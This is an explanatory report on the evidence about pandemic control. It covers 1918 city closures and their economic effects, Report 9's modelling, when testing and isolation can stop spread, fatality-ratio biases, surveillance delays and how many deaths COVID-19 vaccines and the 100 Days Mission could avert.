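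Many cities had second waves. Markel and colleagues found no city where deaths peaked again while the first set of measures was still in force. They argue that each city with two peaks served as its own control, because deaths fell after officials imposed measures and usually rose after officials lifted them. The rises are more informative than the falls, since officials mostly acted when deaths were climbing and every epidemic eventually declines. The study also compared only first peaks, so a city whose second peak was higher looks more successful than it was.

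### Whether the early cities had other advantages

The autumn wave moved mainly from east to west, which gave western cities time to prepare. Omaha's health commissioner banned gatherings early because of what had happened in the East. But residents had also read the reports from the East and may have avoided crowds without being ordered to. The virus may also have weakened as it spread. *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2022) cites a historian who thinks any weakening was too slow for a few weeks to make a difference.

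Comparing neighbouring cities avoids most of this problem. Influenza reached Minneapolis and St. Paul, which face each other across the Mississippi, at about the same time. Minneapolis closed schools and banned gatherings in October, while St. Paul stayed largely open into November. Minneapolis had 267 excess deaths per 100,000 people and St. Paul had 413. This striking difference comes from only one pair of cities, however. Grand Rapids, Michigan, had the lowest death rate of all 43 cities even though it acted 17 days after deaths began to rise sharply.

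The records of what cities did are also open to dispute. In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, the historian John Barry objects to classifying Chicago as one of the earliest cities to act. On the date used for that classification, the state banned public funerals and the city told teachers to inspect schoolchildren. Chicago's most substantial measure came three weeks later, at the height of the epidemic. Barry also doubts that New York seriously enforced the quarantine that makes it the earliest city in the study to act. Markel's team restated its overall finding in CDC's *A Commentary on the JAMA Study's Interpretation of the Influenza Experiences*.

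Even if closures did reduce deaths, they may not have reduced influenza infections. Brundage and Shanks think influenza spread too fast in large cities for closures to have slowed it much. They suggest that isolation and distancing saved lives by keeping influenza patients away from the bacteria that cause pneumonia. If so, closures would save fewer lives today in countries where antibiotics are available and few people carry pneumococcus. This explanation fits the lower total of deaths better than it fits the flatter curve, which slower transmission would produce.

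### Two reanalyses with different answers

Officials who expect many deaths may keep measures in place longer, which would make the measures look less effective than they were. Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, tried to correct for this in 45 cities by using only the variation in closures predicted by a city's distance from Boston, where the autumn wave began, and by whether it had a powerful mayor. This method assumes that neither factor affected deaths except through the closures.

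Cities typically differed by about 47 days of measures, counting each type separately. That many additional days lowered the ratio of peak to average deaths by about a quarter. Total deaths fell by only 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 23 percent reduction to a 6 percent increase, so Barro's result is compatible with no effect and also with the 20 percent reduction in the earlier studies. The correction is also weak for total deaths, because distance and type of government predict closures less well once the analysis allows for climate and earlier death rates. Treating New York as having had no quarantine barely changed the results.

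Correia and colleagues compared 18 cities that acted quickly and kept measures in force for a long time with 28 that didn't do both. On average, the first group acted a day and a half after deaths passed twice the normal level, and the second after twelve days. Peak deaths were about 50 percent lower in the first group, and total deaths were 24 to 34 percent lower. The difference remained when they adjusted for longitude, crowding, poverty and air pollution, and also when they left out the westernmost cities. Adjusting for longitude can't remove every effect of advance warning, but it makes location less likely to explain the whole difference.

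The evidence for a lower peak is therefore fairly strong. A reduction of 10 to 30 percent in total deaths is plausible, but the data can't exclude a much smaller effect. Barro offers two explanations for the weak result on total deaths. The closures may only have delayed deaths, or they may have been too short, since school closures and bans on gatherings each lasted about 36 days on average.

### Did early action help local economies?

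In an early version of their study, released in March 2020, Correia and colleagues reported that cities with stricter measures did no worse economically after the pandemic and may have done better. Manufacturing employment had grown faster in those cities between 1914 and 1919. Lilley, Lilley and Rinaldi (2020), in *Public Health Interventions and Economic Growth*, replied that population growth before the pandemic explained the pattern. Western cities, which tended to have stricter measures, had long been growing quickly. After allowing for earlier trends, Lilley and colleagues described the estimated effect on growth as "a noisy zero".

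Correia, Luck and Verner (2020), in *Response to Lilley, Lilley, and Rinaldi (2020)*, pointed out that the critics' population figures for 1917 were Census Bureau estimates, which assumed that each city had kept growing as it had between 1900 and 1910. The 1917 estimate for Seattle was higher than the city's actual population in 1930. But they also confirmed part of the criticism, finding that the cities with stricter measures had grown faster between 1899 and 1909. Adjusting for population in 1900 brought the results closer to the original finding, while the critics' adjustment removed the benefit. Because there was no manufacturing census between 1914 and 1919, the data can't show when in those five years the cities diverged.

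The 2022 version makes the more modest claim that closures did not make the downturn worse. It adds monthly reports from a trade journal, which show similar disruption in cities with strict and lenient measures. Fear of infection had already reduced business. In San Francisco, a theatre's takings fell by 40 percent before the city closed it, and theatre owners supported the closure. The evidence does not establish that early action helped growth, but the measures are also unlikely to have had a large economic cost.

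The closures of 1918 provide little evidence about the cost of closing much of an economy for months. Most cities staggered business hours instead of shutting businesses, and even St. Louis closed non-essential shops and factories for only four days.

### From 1918 to Report 9

CDC's interim guidance of February 2007 recommended starting measures as soon as a state or metropolitan area confirmed its first outbreak of a pandemic strain. The guidance appeared shortly before the three city studies, two of whose authors worked at CDC. Influenza models had also supported such measures. In studies reviewed in *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics*, prolonged school closures and similar measures reduced total cases by 13 to 17 percent, and household quarantine could work better than closing schools. But an expert report quoted by CIDRAP found it almost impossible to say whether any of the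 measures would work in a pandemic.

Ferguson worked on both the models and the historical studies, and many influenza models took their reproduction number (R) from 1918. Because the two were not fully independent, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate lines of evidence would be.

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which adapted a simulation built for pandemic influenza to COVID-19. The team assumed an R0 of 2.4 and an infection fatality ratio of 0.9 percent, and projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody changed their behaviour. In the model, isolating the sick, quarantining their households and distancing older people halved the deaths and reduced peak hospital demand by two thirds, but demand for intensive care was still eight times what hospitals could provide.

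Report 9 therefore favoured *suppression*, which means pushing R below 1 and keeping it there. It cited the American cities of 1918 as evidence that early measures reduced deaths and that transmission rebounded when the measures ended. Those cities had kept up their measures for weeks, but Report 9 envisaged that suppression might be needed for 18 months or more, until a vaccine was available. Britain ordered people to stay at home a week after the report was published.

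### What COVID-19 showed about the assumptions

Report 9 assumed that distancing by the whole population would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75 percent. *Quantifying the importance and location of SARS-CoV-2 transmission events* supports that assumption for New York. Community contacts there fell from about seven per person to below two, a drop of more than 70 percent, and R fell below 1 a week after measures began. In Seattle, contacts started to fall a week earlier than in New York, as the first schools closed.

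Report 9 acknowledged that its scenario with no change in behaviour was less realistic. People stay away from others when deaths rise, as San Francisco's theatre owners noticed in 1918. The 2.2 million deaths were therefore projected for a population that did not respond to the virus, and subtracting the actual toll from that figure would overstate how many deaths government orders prevented.

Estimates of the benefit of acting sooner differ widely. *Timing of social distancing policies and COVID-19 mortality* compared US counties and found that introducing measures a day earlier lowered the death rate by about 2 percent. If infections were growing by 22 percent a day and only the measures stopped them, acting a day earlier should have prevented about 18 percent of the deaths. Voluntary caution before the orders probably explains part of the difference between 2 and 18 percent. By contrast,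 *Outcomes Associated With Social Distancing Policies in St Louis, Missouri* estimated with a model that a delay of one to two weeks would have caused about 3,000 more deaths in a region of 1.3 million people. That figure depends on the model's assumptions about how people would have behaved without orders.

The contrast between St. Louis and Philadelphia in 1918 did not recur in 2020. *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes* compared the two cities with New York, Florida, Texas and California in 2020. All four states adopted very similar measures, so their experience is a poor test of whether such measures work. Children appear to have spread the early coronavirus less than they spread influenza, so school closures could be more effective in an influenza pandemic than they were in 2020.

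### Closures in a modern society

Bootsma and Ferguson estimated that measures in the most successful cities of 1918 reduced transmission by 30 to 50 percent. With an R of 2, a 30 percent reduction leaves R at 1.4 and the epidemic keeps growing, while a 50 percent reduction lowers R to 1, which is just enough to stop the growth. Most people in 1918 had to leave home to work, and Markel and colleagues found no ban on shopping for food or medicine. Remote work and home delivery now allow many people to avoid most contacts for months. Nurses, factory workers and delivery drivers cannot do this, so a model that applies the average reduction to everyone will underestimate infections among them and their households.

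Measures in 1918 could delay infections, but there was no effective vaccine to wait for. Today, an infection delayed until the person is vaccinated may never happen. Suppose again that R0 is 2, and that measures hold infections to 10 percent of the population until everyone else receives a fully protective vaccine. The measures would then prevent seven eighths of the infections that would otherwise occur, while temporary measures without a vaccine could prevent three eighths at most. Most of that gain would be lost if people abandoned the measures a few months too early.

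Australia kept the 1918 pandemic out until early 1919 with a strict maritime quarantine, and Barro puts the country's overall death rate at 0.3 percent, compared with an average of 1.4 percent for 48 countries. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* (Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund, 2025) reports that eight of 14 local areas in Alaska that took measures avoided the outbreak. The study has no comparison group of areas that took no measures, and remoteness must have helped. A long delay was possible where few people arrived and officials could control the ports, but few large countries could reproduce those conditions.

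The 10 to 30 percent reduction from 1918 therefore suits a scenario in which people accept only four to six weeks of partial closures and no vaccine arrives in time. Modelling longer measures requires current data on contacts, an estimate of how long people will comply and a date for the vaccine.

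## What testing and surveillance change

The closures of 1918 applied to everyone because nobody could tell who was infected. With a test, officials can isolate infected people instead. Testing also gives researchers a count of infections to compare with deaths, and it can reveal a new virus while few people have it.

### From fifteen years to two weeks

Humphreys describes how many doctors in 1918 blamed the pandemic on *Bacillus influenzae*, or Pfeiffer's bacillus, and so tried vaccines against it, often in orphanages and asylums and without suitable control groups. Most researchers who published results concluded that their vaccine worked.

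During the 1918 pandemic, many researchers already knew that viruses could cause disease, according to *The Efficiency of Bacterial Vaccines on Mortality during the 'Spanish' Influenza Pandemic*. But they couldn't show which organism caused influenza. In March 1923, *The Virus of Influenza* still described bacteriologists as divided between Pfeiffer's bacillus and something small enough to pass through the finest filters. When influenza returned at the end of 1932, Wilson Smith, Christopher Andrewes and Patrick Laidlaw joined a race among laboratories to find the cause, according to *From plaques to pocks*. *Swine influenza A (H1N1) strikes a potential for global disaster* reports that Smith's team isolated the influenza A virus from ferrets in 1933.

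The same work took days in 2009 and 2020. The dates in the table come from CDC's *The 2009 H1N1 Pandemic* (2010) and Corman, Landt and colleagues' *Detection of 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) by real-time RT-PCR* (2020).

| Step | 2009 influenza | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 15 April: a laboratory detects the virus in a Californian child | 31 December 2019: WHO learns of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan |
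| Public genome | 24 April (9 days later) | 10 January (10 days later) |
| Test | 28 April: US regulators authorise it (13 days later) | 13 January: WHO receives a protocol (13 days later) |

Corman and colleagues designed their test without a sample of the virus. Social media reports had mentioned a virus like the one that caused SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread in 2003, so the team prepared candidate tests from 375 known sequences of related viruses. They then chose the three that best matched the new virus's genome. Designing a test for a virus without well-studied relatives would probably take longer.

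Both timelines leave out the spread before anyone noticed the virus. The first known patient in Wuhan entered hospital on 12 December, 19 days before WHO heard of the outbreak. In 2009, some of the infected Mexicans whose samples CDC tested had fallen ill before the first two Californian patients, both children. Detecting those two cases was partly luck, because one child was in a clinical study and the other in an influenza surveillance project. Ordinary clinics might have treated both without identifying the virus.

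### When isolating the sick is enough

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when isolation can stop an epidemic without drugs or vaccines. Besides R, the answer depends on p, the share of transmission that happens before anyone can isolate the infected person. This includes transmission from people who never develop symptoms. If health workers isolate a share e of cases, then:

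**R with isolation = R × (1 − e + e × p)**

The cases they miss infect as many people as before, while the cases they isolate cause only a fraction p of their usual infections.

If R is 2 and the share of transmission that occurs before isolation, p, is 30 percent, isolating every case lowers R to 0.6 and the epidemic shrinks. If p is 60 percent, isolation lowers R only to 1.2 and the epidemic grows. Isolating every case can't stop an epidemic when p exceeds 1/R, because each infected person then infects more than one other, on average, before isolation begins. The table gives the reproduction number with isolation for an initial R of 2.

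| Transmission before isolation (p) | All cases isolated | 75% isolated | 50% isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.65 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

SARS was a favourable case. Patients carried the most virus five to ten days after falling ill, and Fraser and colleagues estimated p at less than 11 percent. With an R0 of 3, in the middle of their range for Hong Kong, health workers had to isolate about 75 percent of cases. Patients in Hong Kong often entered hospital two or more days after their first symptoms, but the delays shortened during the outbreak. Health authorities contained SARS after about 800 deaths.

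For influenza, they put p between 30 and 50 percent and concluded that the disease would be very hard to control even with 90 percent effective quarantine and contact tracing. That conclusion allows for R0 values as high as 21, the upper limit from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school. At an R of 2, close to most estimates for cities in 1918, isolating 90 percent of cases would leave R between 0.74 and 1.1, so control is at least conceivable.

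The estimate of p may be too low, however. It relies partly on an unpublished Soviet experiment, and it assumes that everyone who catches influenza develops symptoms. If a third of infected people never developed symptoms but were as infectious as the rest, p would rise to between 53 and 67 percent, and isolating every sick person would not be enough at an R of 2. Delays in isolation also raise p. Someone who starts to feel ill at work may stay until the end of the day, which is a long time for a disease that spreads as fast as influenza.

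COVID-19 was harder to contain than SARS for the same reason. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* attributes COVID-19's continued circulation largely to the substantial share of infections that come from people without symptoms. At the R0 of 2.4 assumed in Report 9, isolating the sick can't stop the epidemic if that share exceeds 42 percent. Countries could still add other measures, and Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China pursued elimination for a time.

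Isolation that is not enough to bring R below 1 by itself can do so when combined with other measures. If closures had already lowered R from 2 to 1.4 and p was 30 percent, isolating half the cases would lower R to 0.91.

### Testing and tracing in practice

Testing people who feel well lowers p, because some of them can isolate before they infect anyone. If R is 2, p is 60 percent, and regular testing prevents a third of this early transmission, p falls to 40 percent. Perfect isolation would then bring R down to 0.8 instead of 1.2.

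Testing whole populations also requires a very low rate of false positives. Corman and colleagues tried their test on 297 samples from patients with other respiratory infections. Four reactions were weakly positive at first but negative when repeated, so none counted as a false positive. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, testing a million people of whom 1,000 were infected would produce about 10,000 false positives, ten for every infection. Repeat tests could remove most of these but would require more laboratory capacity.

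Contact tracers try to find and quarantine the people a patient has infected. In simulations by Fraser and colleagues, tracing reduced transmission up to fourfold beyond what isolation alone achieved, provided isolation was more than 90 percent effective. This is a best case because the simulations assumed that every contact was traced immediately. Tracers start from known patients, so the contacts of a missed case go untraced. If health workers find half the cases and tracers reach half of those patients' contacts, they reach only a quarter of all contacts.

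Influenza is hard to trace mainly because it spreads quickly. Suppose a patient infects a colleague on Monday, takes a test on Tuesday and gets the result on Wednesday, and tracers reach the colleague on Thursday, three days after infection. On the influenza curve that Fraser and colleagues assume, with an average generation interval of three days, the colleague has already caused about 60 percent of the infections they will cause. If the patient had tested at home on Tuesday and warned the colleague immediately, that share would have been about 14 percent. For SARS, the share would have been less than 1 percent even after three days.

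Thompson and colleagues note that phone apps can speed up contact tracing, but that uptake and success varied during COVID-19. They also recommend tracing backwards to find who infected a patient, since a small share of infected people often causes a large share of infections. The person who infected a patient is therefore more likely than a typical patient to have infected others.

A test is of limited use without the laboratories to run it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's seventh report (2026) covers testing, tracing and isolation. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the country had a reliable test in January 2020, but a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity had halted widespread community testing by March. Policymakers then had little information on transmission as the virus spread rapidly. Many people also received too little financial and practical support to isolate, which reduces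 e in the formula even when testing works well.

Testing capacity was also limited in 2009. Between May and September, CDC sent laboratories in 140 countries more than 1,000 test kits, enough for at least a million samples in total, but it estimated in late June that at least a million cases had already occurred. A supply of that size can show where a virus is spreading but is far too small to find most infected people. A modeller therefore needs separate assumptions for the date of the first test, the number of tests per day and the share of people who isolate after a positive result.

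### What a fatality ratio counts

The household surveys of 1918 counted illnesses that people remembered. Modern surveillance counts positive tests, and antibody surveys estimate how many people were infected, including those who never noticed. Researchers have to adjust for these differences before they compare fatality ratios.

*Analysing Multiple Epidemic Data Sources* (De Angelis and Presanis, 2018) describes severity as a pyramid, with all infections at the base, smaller numbers of people with symptoms, in hospital and in intensive care above them, and deaths at the top. Surveillance usually detects a larger share of severe cases than of mild ones. Suppose a virus infects 100,000 people and kills 10 of them, an infection fatality ratio of 0.01 percent. If laboratories confirm only 1,000 of the infections but 8 of the deaths, the apparent ratio is 0.8 percent, 80 times the true one.

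Early in an epidemic, another error works in the opposite direction but doesn't necessarily cancel the first. Some recent patients will die later, so dividing deaths so far by cases so far gives a fatality ratio that is too low. If cases grow by 22 percent a day and deaths come ten days after diagnosis, the ratio is about seven times too low.

Early impressions of the 2009 pandemic were too pessimistic. Mexico reported many severe illnesses and deaths, and on 27 April CDC advised Americans to postpone non-essential travel there. By June, most Americans who had caught the virus had recovered without hospital treatment. CDC had also warned that recorded cases would jump as wider testing detected more infections, giving a more accurate picture of the outbreak.

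*Synthesising Evidence to Estimate Pandemic (2009) A/H1N1 Influenza Severity in 2009–2011* (Presanis, Pebody and colleagues, 2014) combines several imperfect sources to estimate severity in England. The model multiplies the chance that an infection causes symptoms, the chance that a person with symptoms enters hospital, and the chance that a hospital patient dies. If these were 50, 1 and 4 percent, for example, the infection fatality ratio would be 0.02 percent. The model also estimates the share of events that each surveillance system missed.

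Antibodies in leftover blood samples helped show how many people had been infected. If 10 percent of samples contain antibodies before a wave and 25 percent do afterwards, about 15 percent of the population caught the virus. The main analysis excluded samples taken after the second wave because vaccination also produces antibodies, and the people sampled then may have been more likely than others to be vaccinated or infected.

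Presanis and colleagues' estimates for the second wave depended heavily on whether they included the later samples. Without those samples, they estimated an attack rate of 11.2 percent and an infection fatality ratio of 0.009 percent (range 0.004 to 0.014 percent). Including them raised the attack rate to 28.4 percent and lowered the fatality ratio to 0.0027 percent (range 0.0024 to 0.0031 percent). The two fatality ranges don't overlap, so neither covers the full uncertainty. Both estimates describe a mild pandemic, and a modeller who needs one figure should test both.

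Average severity probably rose over England's three waves, but infections also shifted from schoolchildren to adults, so the rise does not show that the virus became more dangerous. Between the second and third waves, the number of hospital trusts reporting admissions also fell from 129 to 23. For 1918, nobody has comparable data to separate a change in the virus from a change in who caught it or how well doctors recorded cases.

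Comparisons between the 1918 and 2009 pandemics also depend on whether fatality is measured per illness or per infection. If 2 percent of people who fell ill died in 1918 and 0.009 percent of those infected died in 2009, the 1918 virus looks about 220 times as deadly. But if only half the infections in 2009 caused symptoms, 0.018 percent of people who fell ill that year died, and the 1918 virus was about 110 times as deadly per illness. Mixing the two measures can also inflate a projection. In a country of 50 million people where 60 percent of the population is infected and 30 percent falls ill, a fatality ratio of 2 percent per illness means 300,000 deaths. Applying that ratio to all infections would give 600,000.

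### How early surveillance would notice a new virus

Early detection gives hospitals time to prepare and lets work on a vaccine start sooner. If infections grow 22 percent a day, an outbreak has about a quarter as many infections when it is detected a week earlier.

Suppose that 2 percent of infected people enter hospital and that hospitals identify the new virus in one in five of them. Each infection then has a 0.4 percent chance of being detected, so on average it takes about 250 infections to get the first detection. If that patient's test result arrives ten days after infection, the total will have grown to about 1,800 by then. If only 1 percent of infected people entered hospital, the virus would typically infect about twice as many people before hospitals identified it.

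Sewage testing could detect an outbreak sooner than hospital testing because infected people can shed virus without seeing a doctor. If shedding began two days after infection and patients entered hospital on the seventh day, sewage testing could detect an outbreak about five days earlier, provided it could pick up the virus while few people had it. A positive sample would not show who was infected, and near farms the virus could come from animals.

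Infected travellers can reveal an outbreak that local testing has missed. Corman and colleagues list four announcements of infected travellers from Wuhan between 13 and 19 January 2020, in Thailand, Japan and South Korea. WHO knew of only 282 confirmed cases worldwide on 20 January. Researchers can use such cases to estimate the size of an outbreak. If 3,000 residents of a city of 10 million fly abroad each day, and an infection stays detectable for ten days, an infected resident has a 0.3 percent chance of flying abroad while detectable. Four infected travellers would then imply about 1,300 infections in the city, and more if airports or clinics abroad had missed other infected travellers.

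Genetic sequencing can show whether a virus is new and whether it is changing, but only if laboratories share the results promptly. Avian Flu Diary's *IJID Review Article* (2026) cites research that found laboratories took seven months on average to submit H5N1 genomes to an international database, and sometimes one to two years. Scientists need recent sequences to see whether H5N1 is adapting to people. In 2009, CDC published the new H1N1 virus's genes nine days after its first detection.

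Routine surveillance also has gaps. Many countries rely on *sentinel surveillance*, in which selected clinics test some of their patients. ECDC warned in 2024 that these systems were not sensitive enough to detect a new virus such as bird flu in the general population in time for control measures. In 2023 the UK Health Security Agency estimated that dozens or hundreds of people could catch H5N1, possibly over weeks or months, before surveillance detected the virus. Avian Flu Diary describes an analysis of 195 countries that found little public evidence for the countries' own ratings of their readiness to detect new diseases, which averaged 66 percent. A model that starts control measures when the first person is infected, or soon after, therefore assumes much better surveillance than most countries have shown.

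## What vaccines change, and how soon they must arrive

In the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, vaccines arrived too late, or in too few doses, to prevent most deaths. In the COVID-19 pandemic, most deaths came after vaccination began, so vaccines could prevent many more.

### When vaccines arrived in past pandemics

The table compares the date of the first vaccine with the date of the main peak in each pandemic. For the 1957, 1968 and 2009 pandemics, both dates are for the United States.

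| Pandemic | First detection of the virus | First vaccine | Main peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 1933 | None against the virus | Autumn 1918 |
| 1957 | February 1957 | Late summer 1957 | October 1957 |
| 1968 | July 1968 | November 1968 | Around New Year 1969 |
| 2009 | April 2009 | Autumn 2009 | Autumn 2009 |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | December 2020 | 2021 |

The vaccines of 1918 contained bacteria. Shanks (2018), in *The 'Influenza' Vaccine Used during the Samoan Pandemic of 1918*, describes one made from killed cultures of several respiratory bacteria, which the Australian military used in Samoa. Later analyses suggest it may have helped, though nobody knows how. *The Efficiency of Bacterial Vaccines on Mortality during the 'Spanish' Influenza Pandemic* argues that vaccines from reputable makers reduced deaths in Australia, in some cases perhaps by more than modern influenza vaccines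 do.

By contrast, *Assessing the State of Knowledge Regarding the Effectiveness of Interventions* lists the 1918 vaccines as an exception to the general finding that pandemic vaccines prevent infection. Both views could be right, because a bacterial vaccine can't stop influenza but might prevent some of the pneumonia that follows.

The 1918 comparisons of vaccinated and unvaccinated people are hard to trust, however. Anyone vaccinated midway through an epidemic had already survived its first weeks, so vaccinated people could have a lower death rate even if the vaccine did nothing. Modellers don't need to know whether the vaccines worked, because the 1918 death rates already include any effect they had.

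In 1957 manufacturers had some time over the summer to make vaccine. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* reports that American laboratories first isolated the virus in June and that the pandemic peaked in October. Saunders-Hastings and Krewski explain that the virus spread little in American communities until schools reopened. Manufacturers had some vaccine before the peak, but most Americans had not received it. In 1968 only weeks separated the first doses from the peak.

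Before the 2009 pandemic, governments had prepared for the wrong virus. *Towards universal influenza vaccines?* describes how developers had tested vaccines against H5N1 bird flu, but the pandemic virus was an H1N1 strain from pigs. The first doses of vaccine against it took more than six months to arrive, and Shanks notes that the pandemic in the United States was largely over by the time vaccine was available there.

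The first COVID-19 vaccination outside a trial took place on 8 December 2020, about eleven months after the virus's genome became public. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) uses a model to estimate that about 18 million people outside China had died in the pandemic by 8 December 2021, roughly 6.4 million before vaccination began and 11.6 million in the year that followed.

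### How much time an epidemic allows

If each infected person infects R others exactly G days later, the time in which infections grow from N₀ to N is:

**time = G × ln(N / N₀) / ln(R)**

With an R of 2 and a generation interval of three days, infections double every three days. Growth from 100 infections to 100 million takes about 20 doublings, or 60 days. A vaccine ready on day 100 would arrive 40 days after infections reached 100 million.

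If control measures held R at 1.2, infections would double about every 11 days, and the same growth would take about 230 days. On day 100 there would be only about 44,000 infections. The table gives the times for other values of R, including 1.65, the median estimate for the main wave of 1957.

| R | Doubling time | From 100 to 100 million infections |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3 days | 60 days |
| 1.65 | 4 days | 83 days |
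| 1.4 | 6 days | 123 days |
| 1.2 | 11 days | 227 days |
| 1.1 | 22 days | 435 days |

The calculation treats the world as one evenly mixed population with a constant R, but a virus takes time to reach each country, and R changes with the seasons and people's behaviour. The table might suggest three months from detection to peak, but the 1957 virus took eight. The formula also leaves out growing immunity. This matters little worldwide, since 100 million is just over 1 percent of humanity, but immunity would slow growth much earlier in a single country.

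Other simplifications make the times too long. If the intervals between infections vary, as in the two-stage model used earlier to estimate R, with 1.5 days in each stage, the growth takes 50 days at an R of 2 and 217 days at 1.2. There will probably also be more than 100 infections when developers start. If there are 1,800, the number in the earlier hospital surveillance example, the times with fixed intervals fall to 47 and 180 days.

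Delaying control measures leaves much less time to deliver a vaccine. If R is 1.2 from the start, infections reach 100 million after about 227 days. If growth is uncontrolled for the first 30 days, with R at 2, and R then falls to 1.2, infections reach 100 million after about 143 days, which is 84 days sooner.

Lowering R from 2 to 1.2 requires a 40 percent cut in transmission. The most successful American cities of 1918 achieved cuts of that size, but only for weeks, and people waiting for a vaccine would have to sustain them for months. A vaccine's value therefore depends on what slows the epidemic before it arrives, such as the season, distancing or the isolation of infected people. A model that starts vaccination on day 100 must include a value of R for each of the preceding days.

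### How many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented

Researchers use models to estimate how many deaths vaccines averted, because nobody can observe the same pandemic without them. Watson and colleagues fitted a compartment model with age groups to excess deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that 31.4 million people would have died without vaccines in the first year of COVID-19 vaccination, 19.8 million more than with them. When they fitted the model to officially reported deaths instead, the estimate of deaths averted fell to 14.4 million.

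A 2025 study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues produced a far lower estimate of 2.5 million deaths averted, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* reports that people aged 60 and over accounted for 90 percent of the lives saved.

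In *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) give two main reasons why the estimate of Watson and colleagues is higher than most other global estimates. It uses excess deaths, and it counts people whom vaccines protected indirectly by reducing transmission. Watson and colleagues attributed about a fifth of the averted deaths to indirect protection. Without that fifth, the 14.4 million falls to about 11.4 million, which is still more than four times the estimate of Ioannidis and colleagues, even though theirs covers a longer period.

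Most of the remaining gap must come from assumptions about how many people would have caught the virus, how many of them would have died and how well the vaccines worked. Ignoring indirect protection, the calculation is:

**deaths averted = people vaccinated × share who would have been infected × infection fatality ratio × vaccine effectiveness against death**

Suppose a billion older people are vaccinated, and that without the vaccine half of them would have been infected and 2 percent of those infected would have died. If the vaccine prevents 90 percent of those deaths, it saves 9 million lives. If the three values are instead 25, 1 and 75 percent, it saves about 1.9 million. The two estimates differ almost fivefold, although no single assumption differs by more than a factor of two.

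Such models can't show that vaccines save lives because they assume it, as a sceptical UnHerd article (2025) points out. The evidence that the vaccines prevent severe illness comes from trials and from comparisons of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The models only estimate how large the total benefit was.

The high estimate depends heavily on how people would have behaved without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that each country's contact patterns and restrictions would have been the same, although many governments relaxed restrictions because people were vaccinated. Without vaccines, governments would probably have kept more restrictions, and people would have been more cautious.

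The projected death toll is also high for a population as young as the world's. The model covers about 6.3 billion people, so 31.4 million deaths in one year would be 0.5 percent of them. If two thirds had been infected once that year, the infection fatality ratio would have averaged about 0.75 percent. Report 9 assumed 0.9 percent for Great Britain, where people are much older on average. Overcrowded hospitals, the more severe delta variant and repeat infections could explain some of the high toll.

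The 19.8 million is therefore best read as how many more people would have died if countries had reopened as they did but without vaccines. If countries without vaccines would have been more cautious, a reasonable estimate of the lives saved is between a few million and somewhat below 20 million.

The vaccines were a good investment across that whole range. Benjamin and colleagues put the cost of developing and delivering them at $79 billion and the return at $60 to $809 per dollar, depending on how they valued health. They used Watson and colleagues' modeled estimate of deaths averted. If the benefits were scaled down in proportion to 2.5 million deaths averted, the lowest return would still be more than $7 per dollar.

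Neither estimate can be scaled directly to an influenza pandemic like that of 1918, because COVID-19 killed mainly older people. In the invented age patterns used earlier to illustrate standardisation, people over 65 make up 20 percent of a modern population and 77 percent of the deaths in the old-age pattern, so early doses for this group can prevent most deaths. In the young-adult pattern, people aged 20 to 39 make up 25 percent of the population and 45 percent of the deaths, so the same number of early doses would prevent a smaller share of deaths.

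### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, proposed that the world be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat. This target, the 100 Days Mission, is about a third of the time the first COVID-19 vaccine took.

*Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) models what would have happened if vaccination had begun on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than it did. The model keeps each country's restrictions and pace of vaccination unchanged. In this scenario, the earlier start prevents a further 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 57 percent of the excess deaths in that period.

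Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.8 million of these deaths and high-income countries for 1.3 million. Many high-income countries had vaccinated widely before the delta variant arrived in 2021, while India and others suffered large waves when few people were protected. Earlier vaccination would have helped those countries most.

The next table shows how the result changes if governments relax restrictions sooner or if countries also have more doses and better ways to deliver them.

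| Restrictions | Deaths averted, earlier start only | Deaths averted, with more doses and better delivery |
|---|---|---|
| As they were | 8.3 million | 11.0 million |
| Lifted slowly, schools first | 7.1 million | 10.3 million |
| Lifted over two months once coverage is high | 5.8 million | 9.2 million |

In the scenario with 5.8 million deaths averted, countries also spend an average of 70 fewer days under restrictions. Barnsley and colleagues consider 11.0 million averted deaths unlikely, because countries with that many vaccinated people would have reopened sooner.

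CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* uses the 8.3 million figure to argue for the target. CEPI also helped fund the study, though the researchers report that they had full freedom in designing it. A bigger concern is that the study builds on the model of Watson and colleagues, so if that model exaggerates the effect of vaccines, the study probably does too. The scenario also requires factories to have doses ready in April 2020, when no company had made a coronavirus vaccine at that scale.

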